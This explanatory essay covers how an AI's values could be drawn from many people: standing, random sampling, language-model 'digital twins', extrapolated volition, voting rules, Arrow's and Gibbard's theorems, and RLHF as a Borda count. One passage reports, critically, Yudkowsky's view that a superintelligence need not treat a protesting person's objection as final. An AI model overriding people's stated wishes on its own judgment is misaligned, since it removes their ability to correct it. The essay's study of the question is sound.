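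Other mammals would have no standing, for three reasons. First, if humans ought to care about animals, their extrapolated preferences should reflect that, whereas giving animals standing from the start could be an irreversible mistake. Second, animals might have bizarre extrapolated preferences, such as for a world where they rule over other animals that suffer. Third, people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Arbital argues that this is fairer to everyone else than deciding the matter in advance, and that it should work because few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority with strong feelings could prevail.

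The worries about mistakes and bizarre preferences would equally justify counting only the people who build the AI, as Arbital recognises. Its case for including all humans but no animals therefore rests mainly on avoiding conflict. Living humans can support, obstruct or resent the project. Animals and the dead can do none of these things, though the living can still choose to include dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard. The same reasoning leaves out future people, though they may object once they exist. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an arrangement that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

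This reasoning has the same weakness as bargaining, because it ties standing to the ability to cause trouble. Baum thinks the stakes are too high to decide standing this way. People tend to value future lives less than present ones, so the living may not protect the far larger number of people who come later. Robots that learned their values only from humans might run factory farms even more harshly than people do, since they would lack the sympathy that some farmhands feel. But extending standing more widely is also risky. If AIs had standing, someone could copy them until they outnumbered every living creature, and a rule against this might disenfranchise minds as sophisticated as ours.

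A comment on Arbital's article denies that living humans are an obvious group for people to agree on. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence. Others might want to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. The commenter also argues that the aim of avoiding conflict counts against equal weights. Avoiding conflict would mean giving each person enough influence to have no reason to break away, but equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

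The comment makes it hard to defend equal standing for living humans on convenience alone. Defenders of equal standing need a moral argument, such as the one Baum calls procedural, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. That argument supports including children, and it is hard to accept without also including future people and at least some animals.

### Asking a random sample

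Giving billions of people standing doesn't require asking them all. If the procedure only needs to know what share of them hold a view, it can ask a random sample. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the population that holds the view and n is the number of people in the sample. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 1,000 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points.

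The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population size and n is the sample size, but this matters only when the sample is a large share of the population. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of 2.9 percentage points in a town of 10,000 people and 3.1 points in a world of 8.2 billion.

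*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers who can't ask everyone affected by an AI system train it on feedback from a representative group. They would choose the group so that its feedback leads to roughly the same system as everyone's would. Dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals.

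Samples are less reliable when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of the world's people preferred C to A and 45% preferred A to C, a sample of 1,000 would show the wrong majority less than once in a thousand tries. If the split were 50.5% to 49.5%, it would show the wrong majority more than a third of the time. A larger sample easily fixes this. Sampling about 960,000 people would reduce the margin of error to a tenth of a percentage point, and a decision about the whole future could justify that expense.

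Small minorities are harder to sample accurately. A group that makes up 1% of humanity has 82 million members, but a sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten of them, giving a margin of error of about 31 percentage points for the group's views. About 37% of such samples would include no one from a people of 8.2 million. Pollsters can draw a separate sample from each group, but they have to know beforehand which groups matter, and a minority defined by an unusual conviction may not appear in any census.

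The formula also covers only errors due to chance. If people who distrust the procedure refuse to answer, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias caused by their absence.

Unfamiliar questions cause a different kind of error, because people may not have settled views on them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value a gain or loss when it lies in the future. The yearly discount rate ranged from minus 6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no value. Some of the variation came from asking about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from the method of measurement. An AI could therefore save resources for the distant future or use them all now, depending on which questionnaire its designers picked. Observing people's behavior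 doesn't solve the problem, because it can conflict with their stated views. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that followed her stated opinions would save energy.

Designers also have to decide how much to ask each person. Suppose each person compares two options once, and half choose each option. Everyone might be nearly indifferent, or the population might be split into two strongly opposed camps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of types in the population under mild conditions. Roughly, a person's answers are consistent if they have strong views and vary if they don't. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

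### Predicting answers with language models

Conitzer and colleagues also describe how a procedure could include people who never give ratings. Developers would train a model on other people's ratings and descriptions of those people. The model would then predict ratings for a large set of descriptions representative of the population, and an aggregation rule would combine the predictions. Accurate enough predictions would also remove the problem of private information.

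*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The original simulations matched participants' answers about 85% as accurately as the participants did when they repeated the survey two weeks later, by which time some of their answers had changed.

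A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both the interview and other survey answers, the model picked the participant's exact answer 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most popular answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. But in games played for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice.

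Later researchers have mostly used the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as one particular person. Many work with Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. According to the summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the first twins built from it scored about 0.72 on questions held back for testing, or 88% of people's own consistency. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. They scored each twin's answer by how close it came to the person's, so an answer one step off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

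Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running panel of Dutch households in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They gave models people's answers from before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's later answers. The table shows how much a detailed personal record improved the predictions compared with basic facts such as age, sex and income.

| Study | People | Measure | Basic facts only | Detailed record |
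|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, revised | 1,052 | Exact matches | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | Closeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Jia and colleagues, best model | 500 | Exact matches | 51.5% | 53.6% |

A model can therefore score high while capturing little about the individual. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between twins and people was only about 0.20, so the twins were poor predictors of who would score higher than whom. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests, where many models had a low average error because their answers stayed close to what is typical of the population.

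The revised study's better result is probably due partly to the newer model, but also to the choice of questions. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about situations that had little to do with the twins' records. Questions about distant galaxies are more like the ones Peng and colleagues asked, because hardly anyone has said anything relevant to them.

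Models do better at predicting groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84% of the time on opinion surveys. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Assigning the national figures to every group would have given 5.6%, so the gain over this very simple method was modest.

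Accuracy about groups may be enough for a rule that only counts how many people hold each view. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated answers could match a population's totals exactly even if someone shuffled them at random among the people, misrepresenting nearly every individual.

But the totals are often wrong too, and simulating more people doesn't correct them, because twins built on one model share its errors, while errors in a random sample tend to cancel out as the sample grows. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average of ten real people. The same rough calculation gives about 40 people for the revised study by Park and colleagues, where the averages were off by about half as much. So a procedure that can survey 1,000 randomly chosen people has little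 reason to simulate eight billion.

Errors about individuals matter more when a procedure has to find the few people whom a proposal would hurt badly. Jia and colleagues found that models did worst on people with rare patterns of answers and on subjective questions. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that with detailed records, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the differences in how consistent people themselves were, although the gap by religious attendance grew. Better data may therefore remove some of this unfairness, but people with unusual convictions remain the hardest to predict and are also the most likely to reject a proposal.

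### Extrapolating what people would want

Researchers can check a predicted survey answer by asking the person, but nobody can check an extrapolated preference this way, because the better-informed person it describes doesn't exist.

Arbital describes three changes that an AI would make to its model of a person. First, it would add knowledge. Someone who asks for orange juice, for example, would accept lemonade on learning that the juice has run out. Second, it would let the person consider more arguments. Someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Third, it would add self-knowledge. A man who wants to ban green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change his mind if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

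Yudkowsky also includes people's wishes about what sort of person to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. His extrapolated preference would be to spare Steve.

Extrapolating a person's wishes becomes less trustworthy the further it goes, and Yudkowsky proposes three measures of the problem. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not they were given a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today, and it ranges from results they would readily accept once they heard the explanation to results they would find incomprehensible. If people's distant future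 selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, Yudkowsky thinks an AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill their lives with them.

These measures indicate when an AI should be cautious, but they don't specify a single method of extrapolation. Arbital's example of circular preferences shows why one is hard to find. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person takes, work out which they would enjoy most, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. These methods can give different answers, and Arbital acknowledges that the last method's answer may depend on how the helper explains the circularity.

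Designers must also decide whether the imagined person reflects alone or with others. Yudkowsky wants a model of people who "had grown up farther together", partly because company can make people kinder. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Designers must also decide when the reflection should stop, because more of it can lead people to conclusions that most others would find appalling. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

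In the galaxies example, small differences in method could decide the outcome. Suppose group 3 wants the galaxies left wild (option C) because its members love forests and coral reefs. If the method starts with facts, they might learn that nearly all of those galaxies are lifeless rock and gas, and some might decide that new minds (option A) would be better. If six of them switched from C to A, the 55 to 45 majority for C would become a 51 to 49 majority for A. If the method starts with self-knowledge instead, they might realize that they value untouched places, living or not, and would then want C more than before.

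Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people's preferences in the way they would wish. But the AI needs some method to find out what they would wish, and starting with a different method might lead it to a different final one. This is Baum's problem of who votes on who gets to vote, now within a single person. A cautious AI could act only where many reasonable methods agree, which would probably rule out turning people into paperclips. It would not settle the galaxies example, because doing nothing leaves the galaxies wild, which is one of the options in dispute.

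Conitzer and colleagues question a more modest version of the idea, in which developers correct people's feedback for known quirks of human judgement. They ask whether the underlying "true" values correspond to anything real, whether correction might remove useful information, and whether someone could abuse it to discard inconvenient opinions. An extrapolating AI would give its designers far more opportunity for such abuse, since they could dismiss any objection as one the person would have outgrown.

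### Representing people without asking them

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of someone's answer differs from asking them. People who are asked can reject the question, suggest a new option, or change their mind while thinking it over, while a predicted survey respondent only chooses among the answers on offer. This is partly why citizens' panels are used to draft rules. Prediction also weakens the procedural argument for counting everyone. If people should have a say in what affects them, an outcome that matches what they would have said is not enough, just as a government could not cancel an election because its pollsters were sure of the result.

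Yudkowsky saw the danger in claiming to know what others want. He held that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, other humans should treat that as final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He did not apply the same rule to a superintelligence, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for others' own good, whereas an AI might have neither fault. He also saw little moral difference between shooting someone and giving them a genie that grants a fatal wish after they have ignored its warnings.

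The tests of digital twins suggest that a procedure could check this confidence by comparing its predictions with the answers of a random sample of people. Wang and colleagues note that this comparison can correct errors in the average but can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. To protect individuals, the procedure would have to show people what it had predicted for them and let them correct it. Getting people to reply is much easier than getting their consent, but they would again have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that their corrections affected the outcome.

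People can correct an AI's predictions about their preferences best when those predictions stay close to what they want now. If an AI predicts that Fred would choose box B if he knew it held the diamond, Fred can look inside and confirm that he wanted the diamond. But if it predicts that he would give up his religion after a thousand years of thought, his protest today is weak evidence against the prediction, which already implies that he would protest. The procedure must then give priority to either Fred's current preferences or his predicted ones, and more data about Fred can't settle which.

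## Combining rankings by voting rules

After people's preferences have been collected or predicted, a procedure needs a rule for turning them into one choice. Voting rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options. They ignore how strongly people feel, but they also avoid having to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the 1950s started modern social choice theory, thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

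In the galaxies example, the 45 people in group 1 rank new happy minds (A) first, human culture (B) second and wild galaxies (C) last. The 35 people in group 2 rank the options B, C, A, and the 20 people in group 3 rank them C, A, B.

### One population, several winners

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. Here that is A, with 45. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, also gives credit for lower places. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

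| Option | Points from group 1 | Points from group 2 | Points from group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new happy minds | 90 | 0 | 20 | 110 |
| B: human culture | 45 | 70 | 0 | 115 |
| C: left wild | 0 | 35 | 40 | 75 |

B wins because the largest group ranks it second. Yet 65 of the hundred people prefer A to B. Comparing the options two at a time produces no overall winner, because the results form a cycle: A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

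A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins.

Some rules break cycles in a fixed way. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its 20 votes to A, those voters' second choice. A then beats B by 65 to 35. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, here the one for C over A, which leaves the order A, B, C. Both rules elect A, unlike the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which all three rules disagree, so the choice of rule decides the winner. Four voters rank the options XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Z wins under the Borda count, X under instant runoff and Y under ranked pairs.

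### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda each defended particular rules. Arrow instead listed properties that any reasonable rule should have and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
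- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

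Independence is the least obvious condition, and the Borda count violates it. Suppose ten members of group 1 come to like C better than B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but the scores become 110 for A, 105 for B and 85 for C, so A overtakes B. Withdrawing an option can have a similar effect. If C instead drops out, A beats B by 65 to 35, even though C was in last place. Anyone who controlled the list of options could exploit this.

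Independence also excludes information that may matter. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln presumably shouldn't have affected the collective preference between Bush and Gore, but it is less clear that their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, should have had no effect.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short proof of the theorem, built around a single decisive voter. Suppose a rule meets the other four conditions and each voter ranks C either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put C first or last. If it put C below A and above B, every voter could come to prefer B to A without changing how they compare C with either. By independence, C would stay below A and above B, so A would still be above B. But weak Pareto requires B to be above A, because every voter now prefers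 B to A.

Suppose all hundred people rank C last, then move it to first place one at a time. C starts at the bottom of the collective ranking and finishes at the top. It can never be in the middle, so it must jump from bottom to top when one particular person, whom we'll call Maria, moves it.

Maria decides between A and B. Suppose she ranks A first, C second and B third. The people who moved before her still rank C first, the people after her still rank C last, and all of them order A and B however they like. Everyone now compares A with C as they did just before Maria's move, when C was at the bottom of the collective ranking, so A is collectively above C. Everyone compares C with B as they did just after her move, when C was at the top, so C is collectively above B. A is therefore collectively above B, even if the other 99 people all prefer B. By independence, this remains true wherever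 people rank C. Repeating the argument with another option in C's place shows that Maria decides between every pair, which makes her a dictator.

### Ways around the theorem

Each way around the theorem gives up one of the conditions, or Arrow's assumption that people submit only rankings.

| Way out | What it gives up | Result in the galaxies example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, instant runoff or ranked pairs | Independence | B under the Borda count, A under the others |
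| Majority voting among people with similar enough preferences | Unrestricted domain | Not available, because majorities form a cycle |
| Ranking options only where everyone agrees | A complete social ordering | No option is above another |
| Drawing lots | A fixed social ordering | A, B or C, by chance |
| Fixing the ranking in advance | Weak Pareto | Whatever the designers chose |
| Letting one person decide | Non-dictatorship | That person's favourite |
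| Asking for grades | The restriction to rankings | Depends on the grades |

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the research since Arrow that a rule based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. Slightly relaxing the requirement of a social ordering doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences have to be consistent but ties don't, the rule must give every member of some group a veto. The collective ranking then puts one option above another only when all the veto holders agree. If they included someone from each of the three groups in the galaxies example, they could never agree on anything.

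Restricting people's preferences works when everyone judges the options on the same scale. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Each likes the porridge less the further its temperature is from their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such "single-peaked" preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

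Rankings that produce a majority cycle cannot be single-peaked. Morreau (2025) makes this point about Condorcet's example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If the galaxy rankings were single-peaked, the three options would lie along a line and nobody would rank the middle one last, but each option is some group's last choice. Suppose instead that everyone cared only about how far people change the galaxies, with wild galaxies at one end, human culture in the middle and new minds at the other. Group 3 would then prefer human culture to new minds, and human culture would beat new minds by 55 to 45 and wild galaxies by 80 to 20.

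Discussion might bring people to such a shared standard even if they still disagree about the best option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes does this. But group 3 has its own reason for objecting to human culture, and the procedure can't rely on discussion to change that group's mind. A fourth option that beats all three would also end the cycle, if someone could think of one.

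Grades contain more information than rankings. If each person grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable or bad, the rule can rank the options by their median grade, which satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left this possibility out. Grading by median depends on people using the words in roughly the same way. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "excellent", the grades provide no more usable information than rankings, and a close relative of the theorem applies. A shared meaning for "good" would be hard to establish among eight billion people grading uses of distant galaxies.

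Another objection is that Arrow's theorem is about rules that work for every possible set of preferences, whereas a value-setting procedure may run only once, on the preferences people actually have. Economists such as Paul Samuelson raised this objection to Arrow's approach. Arrow replied that people have to choose the rule before they know what the preferences will be. His reply is stronger for a lasting decision. If designers already knew everyone's rankings, they could work out the winner under each rule and pick the rule that gave the winner they wanted. Later economists also proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. Those versions require the rule to treat any two pairs of options alike if people's preferences about them form the same pattern. Critics reject this requirement because it rules out considerations such as fairness.

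### Advisers who still disagree

A procedure could combine people's extrapolated preferences instead of their present ones. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, shows that people who still disagreed after reflection would face much the same problem as ordinary voters. Adler starts from theories on which moral facts depend on what a community of rational, well-informed and impartial advisers would prefer. Adler thinks it is reasonable to doubt the claim, made by some defenders of these theories, that all such advisers would agree. For example, someone could ignore her own place in society and still favour a more equal distribution over a larger total because equality fits the values she grew up with.

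Adler gives every adviser equal weight, keeps Arrow's independence condition and requires the collective ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Unlike Arrow, Adler allows that ranking to leave some options uncompared. If there are at least three options and the advisers could have any rankings, the only rule that meets these conditions is what Adler calls the Unanimity Rule. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. If two advisers strictly disagree about a pair of options, the rule leaves that pair uncompared. Majority voting can also meet the conditions when the advisers' possible disagreements are more limited. But it fails if the rule must also treat the same pattern of preferences alike in different decisions, and the advisers could disagree without limit in enough of those decisions.

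The Unanimity Rule can settle easy cases. If three options differ only in whether nobody, ten babies or 100,000 babies are tortured, the advisers will presumably agree on a ranking. But they may well disagree about whether physical injury, loss of liberty or pain is the worst harm to inflict on a group of people. This distinction between easy and contested cases is much the same as the one Yudkowsky's followers draw between paperclips and pizza toppings. In the galaxies example, people disagree about every pair of options, so the rule ranks none of them.

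This may be acceptable for a moral theory, since there may be no fact about which option is better. But a procedure still has to choose, because doing nothing would favour group 3. Giving up independence would allow a fuller ranking, but the designers would then have to choose among rules like the Borda count, and they couldn't settle that choice by having the advisers reflect further about the galaxies.

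### Voting dishonestly

The ten members of group 1 who moved B below C might have done so because they noticed that B was about to win, not because they had changed their minds. By ranking B last, they lower its score from 115 to 105 and raise C's from 75 to 85, so their favourite, A, wins with 110. A would have won even if only six of them had done this.

They are also taking a risk. Members of group 2 now face their worst outcome, and 26 of them could respond by ranking C, their second choice, above B. C would then win with 111 points, against 110 for A and 79 for B. Group 1 would get its last choice, although it would have got its second choice if everyone had been honest. Borda reportedly replied to such worries that his scheme was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the fifteenth century, wanted the electors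 to swear an oath first.

Switching to a better voting rule does not remove the temptation to misreport preferences. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that if at least three options can win and chance plays no part, the only rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting are dictatorships. Mark Satterthwaite published the same result two years later. Other rules prevent such gains only in uninteresting ways. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Nisarg Shah gives the example of a rule under which the same option always wins, whatever anyone reports.

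The theorem doesn't establish how often voters would gain by submitting a false ranking. In a vote among billions, one person's ranking hardly ever changes the result, so organised groups are a larger danger than individuals. Delegates acting for millions of like-minded people could calculate the most advantageous false ranking and submit it together.

Adding chance allows one more method in which nobody gains by lying. The hundred people could each write down their favourite option and draw one ballot at random, which would give A a 45% chance, B 35% and C 20%. A person's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then they would want it to name their true favourite. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that any rule that is proof against lying, and never picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, must draw a dictator at random, though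 some people may have a larger chance than others. Such a draw never picks a compromise that is everybody's close second choice, even if everyone would prefer the compromise to taking part in the draw.

### Choosing by lottery

A different kind of lottery, the maximal lottery, deals with cycles more directly. It gives each option a probability such that no single option or other lottery would beat the lottery on average, measured by margins of victory in majority votes. In the galaxies example, A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 60, and C beats A by 10.

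Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. If the rival is A, the lottery loses by 30 votes when it draws B, wins by 10 when it draws C, and ties when it draws A itself. Its average margin is 10c − 30b. The same reasoning for the other two rivals gives three conditions, and in a three-way cycle each average margin comes out at exactly zero:

- against A: 10c − 30b = 0, so c = 3b
- against B: 30a − 60c = 0, so a = 2c
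- against C: 60b − 10a = 0, so a = 6b

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 60%, B gets 10% and C gets 30%. A has the highest probability because it beats B, and B beats C, the option A loses to, by the widest margin. If one option beat every other in majority votes, it would win for certain.

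Maximal lotteries never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, and they don't draw a dictator, so Gibbard's second theorem implies that people can manipulate them. In this example, if ten members of group 1 claimed to prefer B to A, A's margin over B would shrink from 30 to 10, and the probabilities would become 75% for A and 12.5% each for B and C. By pretending to like A less, these people would make A more likely to win and their least favourite option less likely.

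Language models already generate text partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this could make their answers to controversial questions fairer, since any single answer leaves out some considerations. A chatbot that answers the same question a million times can give each answer in roughly its proper proportion. But a procedure that decides how to use the galaxies will draw only once. If it draws A, the 35 people in group 2 get their worst outcome forever, even though C had a 30% chance of being drawn.

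A draw can still be defended because it gives every group some chance of getting its favourite, and no official has to decide whose values matter more. But it doesn't remove anyone's reason to resist the result. If A is drawn, 55 of the hundred people would still prefer C, and they could vote to overturn the draw unless something stopped them. A lottery also turns a disagreement about values into a gamble, which some people would find worse than a dull compromise. For a lasting choice, a draw is easiest to defend as a last resort, when nobody can find a compromise and doing nothing would favour one side. If people can divide what is at stake, they could use the same percentages as shares instead of chances.

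### AI training as an election

AI developers already run something close to a vote when they train language models on human feedback. In the standard method, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), by assuming that the probability of a person preferring y to another answer z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

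Finally, they train the language model to give answers with high scores, while keeping it close to its original behaviour. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single true score, as if everyone had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes.

When people disagree, fitting the scores amounts to applying a voting rule. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states the theorem that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking follows because the best-fitting scores must correctly predict how often each answer is preferred on average, and this predicted rate rises with an answer's fitted score.

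If the three uses of the galaxies were three answers and every pair were compared equally often, A would win 55% of its comparisons, B 57.5% and C 37.5%. Solving for the scores puts B about 0.07 above A and 0.55 above C. The table compares people's actual preferences with those the scores imply.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
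| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 80% | 63% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

The scores imply the wrong majority in two of the three comparisons, because no set of scores can represent a cycle. Further training can then magnify a small error. B scores only slightly higher than A, but a model trained hard enough to get high scores will nearly always answer B.

The Borda count tends to reward answers that many people find acceptable and few object to. That may suit a chatbot, though critics complain that it favours bland answers. Some developers first record only which answer the majority preferred in each comparison. The rule then counts how many of these comparisons each answer wins, which would give a three-way tie in the galaxies example.

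Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the winner. Suppose someone adds a second version of option A that everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, each person now gives three, two, one and no points. A gets 210 points, B gets 150, C gets 130 and the copy gets 110. Nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed, but the winner has switched from B to A because the copy gave A's supporters another option to rank above B. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each idea appears in the sample.

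Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. This makes the scores stable, but somebody has to define which answers count as close. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, but they can still change when someone adds a near-copy, however similar it is to the original.

The theorem also assumes that each answer can have its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. This can happen because training optimizes the overall fit, which may mean getting a unanimous comparison wrong to fit many others. The model then violates weak Pareto, the condition that economists find hardest to reject.

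Training on comparisons can also lose welfare, because one comparison per person doesn't show how strongly each person feels. If 51 people slightly prefer X to Y and 49 care enormously about getting Y, X still wins 51 of the 100 comparisons. Researchers measure the possible loss by a rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility under the rule. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that, without further assumptions, this ratio has no upper limit under any rule that avoids chance, and that with many voters the best rule that uses chance is to pick an option completely at random.

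Human inconsistency helps here, since it reveals something about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 5, someone who sees the largest possible difference between two answers picks the better one 99% of the time, and someone who sees a tenth of that difference picks it 62% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

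(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee people more than about 39% of the average utility they could have had. Maximal lotteries achieve this limit. When β is large, the distortion of the Borda count, and so of standard reward learning, is at least about β, which is twice the limit, and at most a constant multiple of β². The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to its original behaviour. The worst-case distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if developers select the pairs for comparison in certain ways. These figures are for the worst populations a method could face, and the loss in an ordinary one may be much smaller.

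*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes another loss to how training weights each source of feedback. Giving a source slightly more weight may raise or lower total welfare, depending on the source. Standard training guarantees only that these effects average to zero across sources. If the weights maximized total welfare, the effect would be zero for every source.

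Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then have the language model compete against versions of itself to give the preferred answer to the same question. Training aims for a way of answering that no rival can beat on average, which for a single question with a fixed list of answers is the maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method keeps the best possible guarantee of about β/2 even when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. But the guarantee gets weaker as β rises, because people who always choose the answer they prefer don't reveal how much they care.

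## Adding up how much people care

Voting rules ignore how strongly people feel. If everyone's utilities are known, for example from their choices between lotteries, a procedure can instead add up those utilities and choose the option with the highest total.

In the galaxies example, new happy minds (A) score 45 × 1 + 35 × 0 + 20 × 0.4 = 53. Human culture (B) scores 57.5 and wild galaxies (C) score 41, so B wins. But the numbers run from 0 to 1 only by convention. Multiplying group 3's numbers by five makes C win, even though the new numbers represent the same preferences, including those between lotteries.

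| Use of the galaxies | Total on the original scale | Total with group 3's numbers multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| A: new happy minds | 53 | 85 |
| B: human culture | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| C: left wild | 41 | 121 |

A much smaller change can alter the result. If we multiply group 3's utilities by k, the totals are 45 + 8k for A, 57.5 for B and 21 + 20k for C. B wins if k is below about 1.56, A wins if it is between 1.56 and 2, and C wins if it is above 2. We cannot tell which k is right from what people choose.

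### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that each person's preferences and society's ranking of the options all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. These axioms require preferences to cover every pair of options and never run in a circle. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options must not change which is better, and no outcome can be so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

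Harsanyi's other assumption was that society respects unanimity. In its modern form, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society does too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does society. It follows that society must rank the options by

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one person's utility and each w is a positive weight for that person.

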